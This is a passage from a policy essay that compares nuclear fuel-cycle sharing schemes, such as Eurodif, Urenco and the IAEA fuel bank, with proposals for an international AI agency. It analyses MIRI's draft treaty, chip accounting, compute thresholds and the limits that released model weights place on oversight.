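That disagreement was hard to resolve because guaranteeing supply conflicted with preventing proliferation. Buyers wanted fuel that no foreign government could cut off for political reasons, and the American law of 1978, which reopened existing supply agreements, had given them reason to worry. Suppliers wanted to be able to stop deliveries because that was their main sanction against customers who broke the rules. The fuel cycle study recorded that governments were unlikely to give up this power. It also noted that uncertainty about supply had already led some countries to seek self-sufficiency earlier than their economies required, so the sanction was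 encouraging countries to build the plants it was meant to prevent.

Countries without the technology also objected, because Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and a rule against new national plants would have left the existing ones with the countries that had built first. The commercial case for sharing then weakened. Orders for reactors fell and the expected wave of reprocessing plants did not come, which made sharing much less urgent.

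### Why the fuel bank got built

Interest in shared ownership returned in 2003, after Iran's plant at Natanz came to light. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, proposed that civilian programmes use plutonium and highly enriched uranium only under multilateral control. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed instead that suppliers sell no enrichment or reprocessing equipment to countries that did not already have working plants. The United States was not alone in wanting limits. According to *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Glaser, 2009), those who saw a problem included the leading nuclear powers and their allies, as well as states without nuclear weapons that wanted to abolish them.

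ElBaradei's expert group, from 26 countries, reported in February 2005. It concluded that a binding rule against national plants would change the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was unlikely any time soon. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear powers took further steps to disarm. The group therefore recommended voluntary measures, ranging from better commercial contracts to jointly owned plants. Its members did not all agree that shared plants were desirable.

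The group also found that the market already met most of the need. Within two years, one Finnish power plant had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. A country with that much choice has little reason to pay for a share in an enrichment plant. It might still want insurance, which the IAEA could offer cheaply.

The fuel bank is insurance of this kind. The IAEA owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about one full load for a large power reactor, stored at a metal works in Ust-Kamenogorsk, Kazakhstan. A country may ask for the uranium if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it cannot buy elsewhere. The French company Orano delivered the first 32 cylinders in October 2019, and Kazakhstan's state uranium company delivered the remaining 28, which held uranium enriched in Russia, in December, according to the International Panel on Fissile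 Materials' *Final shipment of LEU arrived at the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan* (2019). Eisenhower had proposed a bank of nuclear material 66 years earlier, in 1953.

The fuel bank succeeded because it avoided the old disputes by leaving every country free to build its own enrichment plant. The IAEA's Board approved it in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The expert group had suggested that countries buying fuel under a supply guarantee give up such plants while the guarantee lasted. Dropping that condition removed the main objection of countries without the technology, but it also removed most of the bank's ability to limit proliferation.

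Donors paid for the low-enriched uranium bank, so no company had to make a profit from it. The investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million, and the European Commission gave €20 million for the uranium, according to EEAS's *The EU co-funded Low Enriched Uranium Bank becomes operational*. The bank is too small to take business from commercial suppliers.

The host mattered too, because the stock contains a large amount of uranium-235. If the uranium is 4 to 5 per cent enriched, as fuel for such reactors usually is, that amount is 3.6 to 4.5 tonnes, or 48 to 60 significant quantities. Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s and has no enrichment plant, so seizing the stock would not bring it much closer to a bomb.

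### A consortium for Iran

In 2025 the United States proposed a regional consortium to resolve its dispute with Iran over enrichment. Early in February 2026 Iranian officials said they preferred this to a simple shutdown, according to i24NEWS's *Iran signals major nuclear concessions in bid to ease tensions*, which drew on *The New York Times*. Later that month, according to i24NEWS's *Iran to propose to US a temporary halt to uranium enrichment*, Iran was preparing to offer to suspend most nuclear activity for three to five years and then join a consortium, enriching only to 1.5 per cent for medical research, while American negotiators wanted it to dismantle Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan permanently.

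The American envoy Steve Witkoff later said that Washington had also offered to pay for Iran's fuel for ten years if it stopped enriching, and that Iran had flatly refused (Mail.ru, *Уиткофф*). Under the offer, Iran would have depended for a decade on a government that had left the 2015 agreement and was massing forces nearby. Iran may have had other motives for refusing, but the old fear about supply would be enough to explain it.

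The war that began on 28 February shifted the bargaining to other issues. i24NEWS's *Iran presents US 3-step plan* reported that a draft Iran submitted in May included an enrichment freeze of up to 15 years and a return to 3.6 per cent, but ruled out dismantling. By September, Iran was offering to dilute its 60 per cent uranium and send it to a third party, according to The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). At the end of October, Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days* described draft terms that also focused on the stockpile, with China as a possible guarantor.

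### What sharing protects against when others may still build

The IAEA expert group reasoned that the more deeply a multinational team is involved in running a plant, the lower the risk that anyone secretly diverts material, unless the team colludes. But deeper involvement also gives more people access to the technology, and Urenco's centrifuge designs had already leaked this way.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco in 1972. In 1974 he helped translate German centrifuge documents for the Dutch partner, and at the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan, where he used what he had learned to build an enrichment programme. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* reports that his network later supplied enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran's first centrifuges at Natanz were descended from a Dutch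 design.

Khan saw German designs in the Netherlands because the two countries were working together, although lax security was also a major cause of the leak and a purely Dutch programme could have employed him too. Eurodif avoided the risk of sharing designs because France kept the barrier technology from its partners.

The current version of that solution is the "black box", in which the host's staff may not open the machines. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), a US-Saudi nuclear deal reportedly provides for a two-year study of enrichment in the kingdom, with American technology protected in this way. However, President Trump has denied that the deal permits enrichment, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

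A black box protects the design, but it does not stop the host from seizing the plant and running the machines. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and a plant that fuels one large reactor does about 100,000 a year. Turning 650 kilograms of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent into one significant quantity at 90 per cent takes about 1,300 units, if the waste is left about as rich as natural uranium. The plant could do that in roughly five days, plus the time to rearrange it. The partners would know at once that the host had expelled their staff, which is the warning the consultants of 1946 wanted. They would then have perhaps a few weeks to act on it, much less time than the IAEA's Board took just to report Iran to the Security Council.

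Where a consortium builds its plant therefore matters more than who owns shares in it. Eurodif's plant posed no such danger because its host already had nuclear weapons. Putting Iran's enrichment in another country would protect the partners in the same way, but Iran has insisted on enriching at home. After its experience with Eurodif, Iran is unlikely to be satisfied with a share in a foreign plant.

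The other gap in the later schemes was secret plants. None of them had Baruch's rule against national enrichment plants, which *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams 2005) identifies as the reason Baruch expected verification to be fairly simple. Iran's continuing financial interest in Eurodif did not stop it from buying centrifuge designs from Khan's network in 1987.

A shared plant can even make a secret one harder to find. The IAEA expert group warned that a declared plant in a country new to the technology provides cover for acquiring know-how and making purchases, and can mask stray particles of enriched uranium. It thought that good safeguards and the Additional Protocol could reduce this risk, but then the shared plant would depend on the same inspection system whose weaknesses it was meant to fix.

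Shared ownership has worked best among allies that wanted reassurance about one another, as with West Germany in Urenco. To get the clear line that Baruch wanted, governments would have to forbid national plants everywhere, including their own. In 2005 the countries with enrichment plants outside IAEA safeguards were France, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, all of them nuclear-armed.

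## Proposals for an international AI agency, sorted by its powers

Proposals for an international AI agency cover much the same range of powers as the nuclear plans of 1946 to 1956. The strongest would create a laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced AI systems, and the weakest an office to publish standards and call governments together when something alarming happened. Many borrow a nuclear name, such as "an IAEA for AI" or "a Baruch Plan for AI", but the name is often a poor guide to the agency's powers.

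Most of the proposals would regulate training, in which a developer's computers adjust the billions of numbers that determine how an AI system behaves. The amount of calculation used in training, called compute, is a rough guide to how capable the system will be. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Developers train large systems on specialised chips. Several proposals measure a stock of these chips in H100-equivalents, each with the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100.

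### One laboratory for the most advanced systems

In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, described in the *Financial Times* an arrangement he called the Island. Researchers trying to build AI more capable than people would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Attempting this anywhere else would be illegal, and products could leave the Island only once they were provably safe. A few months later the British government put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, but did not adopt the idea.

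Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a similar institution that October, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. Only MAGIC would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would jointly support it, share the benefits, and enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else. Companies could keep building narrow systems for particular purposes.

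This is the ownership model of 1946, with a laboratory in place of the enrichment plants. Hogarth's version lacks the old plan's precaution of spreading the plants among several countries, so the host country would have everything within its reach. Hausenloy and his co-authors set aside whether governments would agree to MAGIC and how they would enforce the moratorium. Leaving out enforcement is a large omission, because an exclusive right is worth little unless someone can find the laboratories that ignore it.

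A joint project could also start with a few friendly countries. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together, in a partnership between governments and companies. The partnership would begin with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Urenco was also a partnership of a few friendly countries, and it too left their rivals free to build their own plants.

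The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is named after the 1946 proposal. Its president, Guerreschi, wants a treaty led by the United States and China that would reliably prevent superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) and grave misuse, and would make power and wealth less concentrated. He takes from Baruch the boldness of the offer and the idea that an American president should make it. International ownership was the central feature of Baruch's plan, but Guerreschi's appeal for funds describes no international owner of laboratories or chips.

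Guerreschi convened the coalition in July 2024. It brings together ten organisations and more than 40 advisers, and was spending about $7,500 a month around the start of 2026. It hopes to win over about a dozen people who could persuade President Trump, including JD Vance, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon. Part of its pitch is that Baruch spoke at the UN on the day Trump was born. Guerreschi also lists prominent people who have invoked the Baruch Plan in connection with AI, including Hogarth, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, but says none of them is a member. On a podcast, Bengio called the plan an avenue to explore, which falls well short of endorsing an international owner.

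### A ban on large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe, so it wants nobody to build it for now, not even an international laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by its governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. States and companies would keep their chips and existing models, but the treaty would limit what they could train.

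Under the fifteen articles described in MIRI's *Summary*, a developer may train any model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Above that level, it must submit its code, data and a compute estimate to the coalition's technical body and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body can pause the run if it finds something alarming. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden, with exemptions for purposes such as medicine. For post-training, which means further training of a finished model, the limit is 10²³ FLOP.

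These limits are well below the compute companies already use. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the ceiling. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a second MIRI draft from If Anyone Builds It, counts any further work on a model that predates the treaty as post-training. Companies could therefore keep selling today's models but could improve their abilities only slightly.

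The rule for chips goes further than registration. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move it into a facility that the technical body monitors. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Three servers with eight H100s each in the same building would exceed the limit. The second draft gives countries 120 days to find and move all such clusters.

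The chip limit affects how long an unmonitored cluster would need to reach the training limits. The second draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The table shows how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need for training runs of different sizes, running continuously at full speed. Half that speed is more realistic and would double the times shown.

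| Training compute | What it corresponds to | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Limit for post-training | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit for all training | 2 years |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025 | 8 years |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | GPT-4 | 40 years |

So the owner of a small cluster could break the reporting rule within a week or two, but would need at least two years to break the ban. Someone trying to cheat would do better to link many small clusters. The second draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they are joined by fast connections or work on the same task. Both drafts would also restrict research.

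The research rules have no counterpart at the IAEA. MIRI's draft would control or prohibit work on training across distant sites, on more efficient AI chips, and on methods that greatly improve general-purpose systems or reduce the compute they need. Without such rules, a developer who found a better method could build a dangerous system while staying under 10²⁴ FLOP. As a precedent, MIRI cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment someone thought of it. Under the Additional Protocol, by comparison, governments only have to declare some of their nuclear research.

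A country accused of a violation has five days to answer. If the coalition's Executive Council confirms the violation, it can require more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the treaty allows cyberattacks or military strikes on places where someone is developing superintelligence. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and cooperate while the others make sure it keeps no means of pursuing superintelligence. In 1993, the Non-Proliferation Treaty required only three months' notice from North Korea and did not require it to hand over its plants.

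MIRI's two drafts differ on who makes decisions. In the November 2025 treaty, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and acts by unanimous consent. Either could presumably block a finding against itself, and the other would then have to rely on the article that lets states take protective action on credible evidence. Scher and colleagues say the arrangement reflects who holds power over AI, and that a small council can change the rules quickly. The second draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency to prevent superintelligence. Its council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and makes most decisions by majority vote. As on the IAEA's Board, no country has a veto.

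Under the second draft, from MIRI, the agency would presume that anyone who trains a system beyond the limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to work out the developer's intentions, as with unlicensed uranium mines under the 1946 plan. The MIRI draft relies on a ban, however, whereas the 1946 plan relied on international ownership.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the will to adopt such a treaty. They also admit that the United States would give up its lead in AI, industry would face costs, and secrets could leak to inspectors.

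### Agencies that inspect or set standards

The best-known call for an inspecting agency came in May 2023 from Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, who wrote that the most advanced AI projects would eventually need something like the IAEA. According to the newsletter Regroup Playbook, they proposed an authority that could examine companies' systems, order audits, check that companies met safety standards and limit how widely they released a system. It would stay out of matters that individual countries should settle.

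The comparison with the IAEA makes OpenAI's proposed authority sound weaker than it was. IAEA inspectors can report on a reactor but cannot order its owner to run it at half power, whereas OpenAI's authority could have told a company how widely to release a product. The same post also suggested a joint government-run project that existing companies would join and an agreed limit on how fast AI capabilities could grow each year. It gave no details of voting, membership or penalties. Within weeks, others had taken up the comparison, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

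Belfield tried to supply the missing details. He borrows three functions from the IAEA for his International AI Agency, which would set safeguards, monitor compliance, and promote research and the sharing of benefits. The agency would grow in five stages out of the government institutes that already test new models. The institutes would first test models, then share data and methods, and then agree on common standards at international summits. After that, the agency would begin to monitor companies, at first by checking that they had published the safety policies they promised. Visits to data centres would come last, and only on a trial basis.

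Belfield's "IAEA for AI" would thus begin with weaker powers than the IAEA had in 1962, when its inspectors first visited a reactor. He argues that a weak start is normal, since the IAEA's early rules covered only small reactors and grew stricter over time. But the early IAEA already had a treaty that gave its inspectors access to the projects it helped.

The stronger part of Belfield's plan is a Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI. Only countries whose AI regulation met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. The actual Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires most members to renounce nuclear weapons, while Belfield would require importers only to regulate AI, and his agency would help them develop it. His agreement is closer to the practice of the 1960s, when countries selling reactors required buyers to accept inspection. The agreement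 would have the weakness Bhabha complained of in 1956, because a country that made its own chips would have little to lose by staying out.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. An international team would check that a government had good rules and enforced them, and the government would regulate its own firms. Belfield contrasts this with the agency he proposes, which could inspect companies and computing clusters directly.

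Regroup Playbook favours an AI agency modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which 52 governments agreed to create in Chicago in 1944. ICAO sets technical standards for aircraft, pilots and air traffic control, and national regulators enforce them. The delegates in Chicago could not agree on who would fly which routes, so they left that to deals between pairs of countries. An "ICAO for AI" would likewise leave chip exports and access to compute to smaller groups. It would also copy aviation's practice of reporting accidents and near misses without blame, so that companies would have less reason to hide them. The agency could not stop a training run or enter a data centre, and its name reflects its powers more accurately than the names of most rival proposals do.

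Of these proposals, only the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, has the support of many governments. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), the signatories asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI systems crossed agreed capability thresholds. They also wanted companies to have independent evaluators test their models before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

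The table applies the points of the earlier nuclear comparison to five of these proposals.

| | MAGIC laboratory, 2023 | OpenAI's authority, 2023 | Belfield's agency and chip agreement, 2024 | MIRI's two-country treaty, 2025 | Finland–Norway call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The laboratory alone develops advanced AI | Companies | Companies, or an allied partnership | States and companies, within limits | Companies |
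| Custody | The laboratory keeps its own systems | None | None | Chips stay in monitored facilities | None |
| Supply | Members share the benefits | Not addressed | Chips only for countries that meet the standards | The technical body approves chip sales and transfers | Access to expertise and testing |
| Inspection | Members police the moratorium | Inspections and audits above a threshold | Monitoring first, visits to data centres later | Inspectors on site, challenge inspections | "Verification", undefined |
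| Punishment | Left open | Limits on deployment | Loss of chip imports | Loss of hardware, sanctions, force as a last resort | None |
| Veto | Left open | Not addressed | Chip exporters would have to apply the penalty | The United States and China each have one | Not addressed |

The two proposals with the most detail on supply both include chips. Chips take the place that uranium had in the nuclear plans, provided that an agency can keep count of them.

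### Where governments stood in late 2026

During the UN General Assembly's main week in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to a count by the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, reported in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. They disagreed on a remedy. Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Singapore wanted a looser framework convention, Britain wanted a set of global principles, and Germany asked for compulsory testing and incident reports.

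The Finnish and Norwegian call began with leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission, and 32 states had signed by November. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing when the call was published. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier systems. The signatories do have one important source of leverage, because the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only manufacturer of the machines that make the most advanced chips. But none of their three demands sets conditions on the sale of those machines.

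France called its own meeting on 9 November. The leaders of Britain and Japan took part, as did the American Treasury Secretary and executives from seven companies, including Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the resulting Paris Call. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and whether humans could lose control of the models. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a public repository. Developers agreed to let qualified outsiders test their systems and to build in ways to shut them down. Governments said they would clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, and the signatories said they would study a new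 mechanism for cooperating on incidents.

The Paris Call builds on the network of government testing institutes, so in practice it carries forward the early stages of Belfield's plan. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement set no timetable and no penalties. Two weeks later, President Macron suggested a penalty by video to a UN summit in Barbados, saying that companies should have to accept the principles to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. It also reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then. Macron would have the buyers set the conditions, whereas in the nuclear case the countries that sold reactors set them. His approach could work for a market the size of the European Union's.

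Barbados has a much smaller market, but its prime minister, Mia Mottley, had the same idea. At the summit she hosted with Guterres in Bridgetown on 23 November, she said that a buyer of AI should be able to insist on an off switch. The participants proposed that countries in a region share pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This would be the closest parallel to Eisenhower's 1953 offer, with computing power in place of uranium, but the proposal did not make access to the chips conditional on inspection.

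At the close, Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). This is less than an agency, and Gill had said beforehand that the framework was not a treaty or a regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for it. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the Bridgetown declaration as a political appeal without firm funding and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the General Assembly planned to discuss responsible AI informally on 15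 December, ahead of a UN dialogue on AI governance in May 2027.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later Trump said AI should stay as it was, according to El Mostrador's *China y EE. UU. establecen un ‘teléfono rojo’ sobre IA* (2026), while Xi Jinping said during his state visit to Washington that it must remain under human control.

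On that visit the two governments nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, so the name does not mean that the two sides are negotiating limits on the systems MIRI fears. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes the Chinese statement, which calls the talks the AI Dialogue. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen a week later.

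Even the incident channel needs rules that do not exist yet. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to share. In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, judged that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries currently allow. MIRI's suggested path to its treaty includes a channel between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, but places it after a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The September passages on AI contain no such promise.

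China has founded an international body called the World AI Cooperation Organization. Klerk.ru reports that 29 states, including Russia, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, that the number later rose to 38, and that the agreement takes effect on 26 November. The organization's tasks are to exchange experience and technology, align national strategies, run joint research and training, and spread the use of AI in industry and medicine. They do not include inspection.

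The companies want more than that, but not all of them want a new agency. During the summer Amodei backed a global standards body, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged Washington to lead on shared international standards for frontier models, according to Regroup Playbook. Hassabis's position leaves the initiative with the United States, the government that has most firmly refused an international authority. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to pace the automated development of AI.

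Specialists in Russia and at the IAEA are sceptical too. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru in October that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is difficult to control.

Grossi, who runs the IAEA, told the Russian news agency RIA Novosti in July that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to keep up with everything happening in Russia, China and the United States, and asked how anyone could put it all in one bag and pretend to govern it. RIA reported in its headline that he opposed global control of AI, which slightly overstates his remarks. He wanted a practical approach with some common criteria, and to work with the leading companies to secure minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation.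 Rosatom also makes Russia's nuclear warheads, and IAEA inspectors have no access to that work.

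## Choosing between ownership and inspection for AI

Before giving an AI agency a power modeled on nuclear oversight, a designer can check whether the conditions that made that power work or fail also hold for AI. The nuclear record suggests five questions whose answers help decide between ownership and inspection.

| Question | Favours inspection | Favours ownership |
|---|---|---|
| What can inspectors count? | Objects or amounts they can check against a list | Nothing reliable, so someone has to be present while the work goes on |
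| How small a hidden amount matters? | More than the error in the count | Less than the error in the count |
| How close is lawful work to the forbidden kind? | Months or years away | Days or hours away |
| Who holds the technology now? | Many holders who will not give it up | One or a few holders willing to hand it over |
| Who would act on a violation? | Governments that can agree in time | Nobody dependable, so the rules must make violations hard to commit |

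In the nuclear case, the choice between ownership and inspection depends on the type of plant. Inspection works fairly well at power reactors, because inspectors can count the fuel and a government would need months to turn its plutonium into a bomb. At a large reprocessing plant, inspectors cannot measure the plutonium accurately enough, and a government could turn it into a bomb within weeks, so the consultants' 1946 argument for ownership still has force there.

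### What inspectors could count

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium and detect their radiation, but AI consists largely of software, data and methods, which nobody can weigh. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI. Several of them focus on chips because, unlike software, chips are physical objects, and few companies can make them.

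The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, thinks the chip supply would be much easier to monitor than the nuclear one, because there are nine nuclear powers but only one ASML and one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the advanced chips. The comparison is slightly unfair, because it compares suppliers with countries that have the weapon. It also leaves out Huawei, which designs AI chips in China but is some way behind. According to *AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

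Chips are also separate items, so a list of them should balance exactly, as it should for sealed cans of plutonium. Suppose a data centre lists 100,000 chips and the agency wants a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 1,000 of them are gone. The IAEA's sampling formula gives the number to check:

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1000)) ≈ 300 chips

In the vault of 400 cans, an inspector looking for four bad ones had to check 211. Here he needs to check only 300 out of 100,000, because finding any one of a thousand gaps would reveal the removal.

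The formula needs a complete list of chips, which nobody has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the stock from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports, and the top of its range for a given chip is typically about twice the bottom. An agency that could read the manufacturers' records would do much better. But checking chips against a register cannot reveal those that were never entered, and Iraq kept its enrichment plants off the IAEA's list in this way.

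The agency would also have to choose a unit for measuring computing capacity. H100-equivalents measure how fast a chip does arithmetic, and by that measure the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold in a year. But according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the stock's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. A register kept in H100-equivalents would therefore understate the growth in relevant capacity if the danger came from running many copies of a finished model rather than from training a new one.

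### How small a hidden amount matters

Take the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty as the line between lawful and forbidden training. Assume that an H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or roughly 40 per cent of its rated speed. Then:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days

A thousand chips would need about a month. Sixteen chips, the most that MIRI would let anyone keep unmonitored, would need five years.

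By the end of 2025 the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A 1 per cent error in accounting for the chips sold would be good by the standards of a nuclear reprocessing plant, but it would amount to the equivalent of 200,000 H100s.

| Training run | Chip-days | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 200,000 chips |
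|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's ceiling | 29,000 | 29 days | 3.5 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 | 580,000 | 19 months | 3 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4 | 14.5 million | 40 years | 72 days |

Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the largest training run in Epoch AI's published figures. In mid-2025, a 1 per cent error in counting the stock of AI chips could have missed enough of them to repeat that run in ten weeks. If the stock was then about 12 million H100-equivalents and grew at Li's rate, it was about 31 million a year later, and a 1 per cent error had grown from about 120,000 to 310,000.

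Nobody could easily hide 200,000 chips in one place, because someone would notice the power lines. The Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At that rate, 200,000 chips would draw about 300 megawatts. A thousand chips would draw about 1.6 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building might use.

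To catch a forbidden run within a month, the agency would have to notice about 1,000 missing chips out of 20 million, or 0.005 per cent. Material accounting at a large reprocessing plant already fails to detect a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium in 7,500, or 0.1 per cent, and chip accounting would have to be about twenty times more precise than that. This is feasible for registered chips, because inspectors count them one by one, but it looks very difficult for chips that have left the register.

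American export controls give some idea of the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips went to many buyers, so they don't amount to one secret laboratory. The United States had laws against the trade and was prosecuting people for it, but outside analysts still cannot say within a factor of five how many chips got through.

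Algorithms improve every year, reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so a fixed compute ceiling gradually permits more dangerous systems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a global mechanism for pausing AI, proposes that an expert panel lower the ceiling whenever a model reaches a known score on broad tests with less compute than before.

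The rate of improvement is uncertain. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that the compute needed falls to a third each year.

| Years after the treaty | Compute for the same ability | Chips needed to finish in a month | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 960 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 320 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 110 | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 36 | 10 weeks |
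| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 12 | 3 weeks |

By the fourth year, a cluster small enough to be exempt from the treaty could train the kind of model the treaty is meant to prevent. Even if the compute needed only halved each year, 16 chips could do this in under four months by then. The panel would have to keep lowering both the ceiling and the exemption, so training that was legal when the treaty began would become a violation, and universities with modest clusters would come under monitoring.

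Meanwhile, the stock of chips is growing. If each year the stock increases 2.6-fold and the number of chips that matters falls to a third, the share of the stock that inspectors must be able to find shrinks about eightfold. Nuclear inspectors have not faced anything like this. Better bomb designs have reduced the plutonium a skilled country needs, but that took decades, and the country still needs kilograms.

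### What anyone can copy

Material accountancy can detect theft because stolen material is missing from the stock. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock would still balance after the theft, with no material unaccounted for and every chip in its rack.

The agency could not recall a model's weights after their release either. The IAEA's Statute lets it ask a government to return material, but when a developer publishes a model's weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does, anyone can download and keep them. In May 2026, Epoch AI judged such models not too far behind the leaders in quality. Running a finished model, or training it a little further, takes far less compute than making it, so a ceiling on large training runs gives little protection once the weights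 are out. Hatz notes that even leading advocates of controlling chips concede that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

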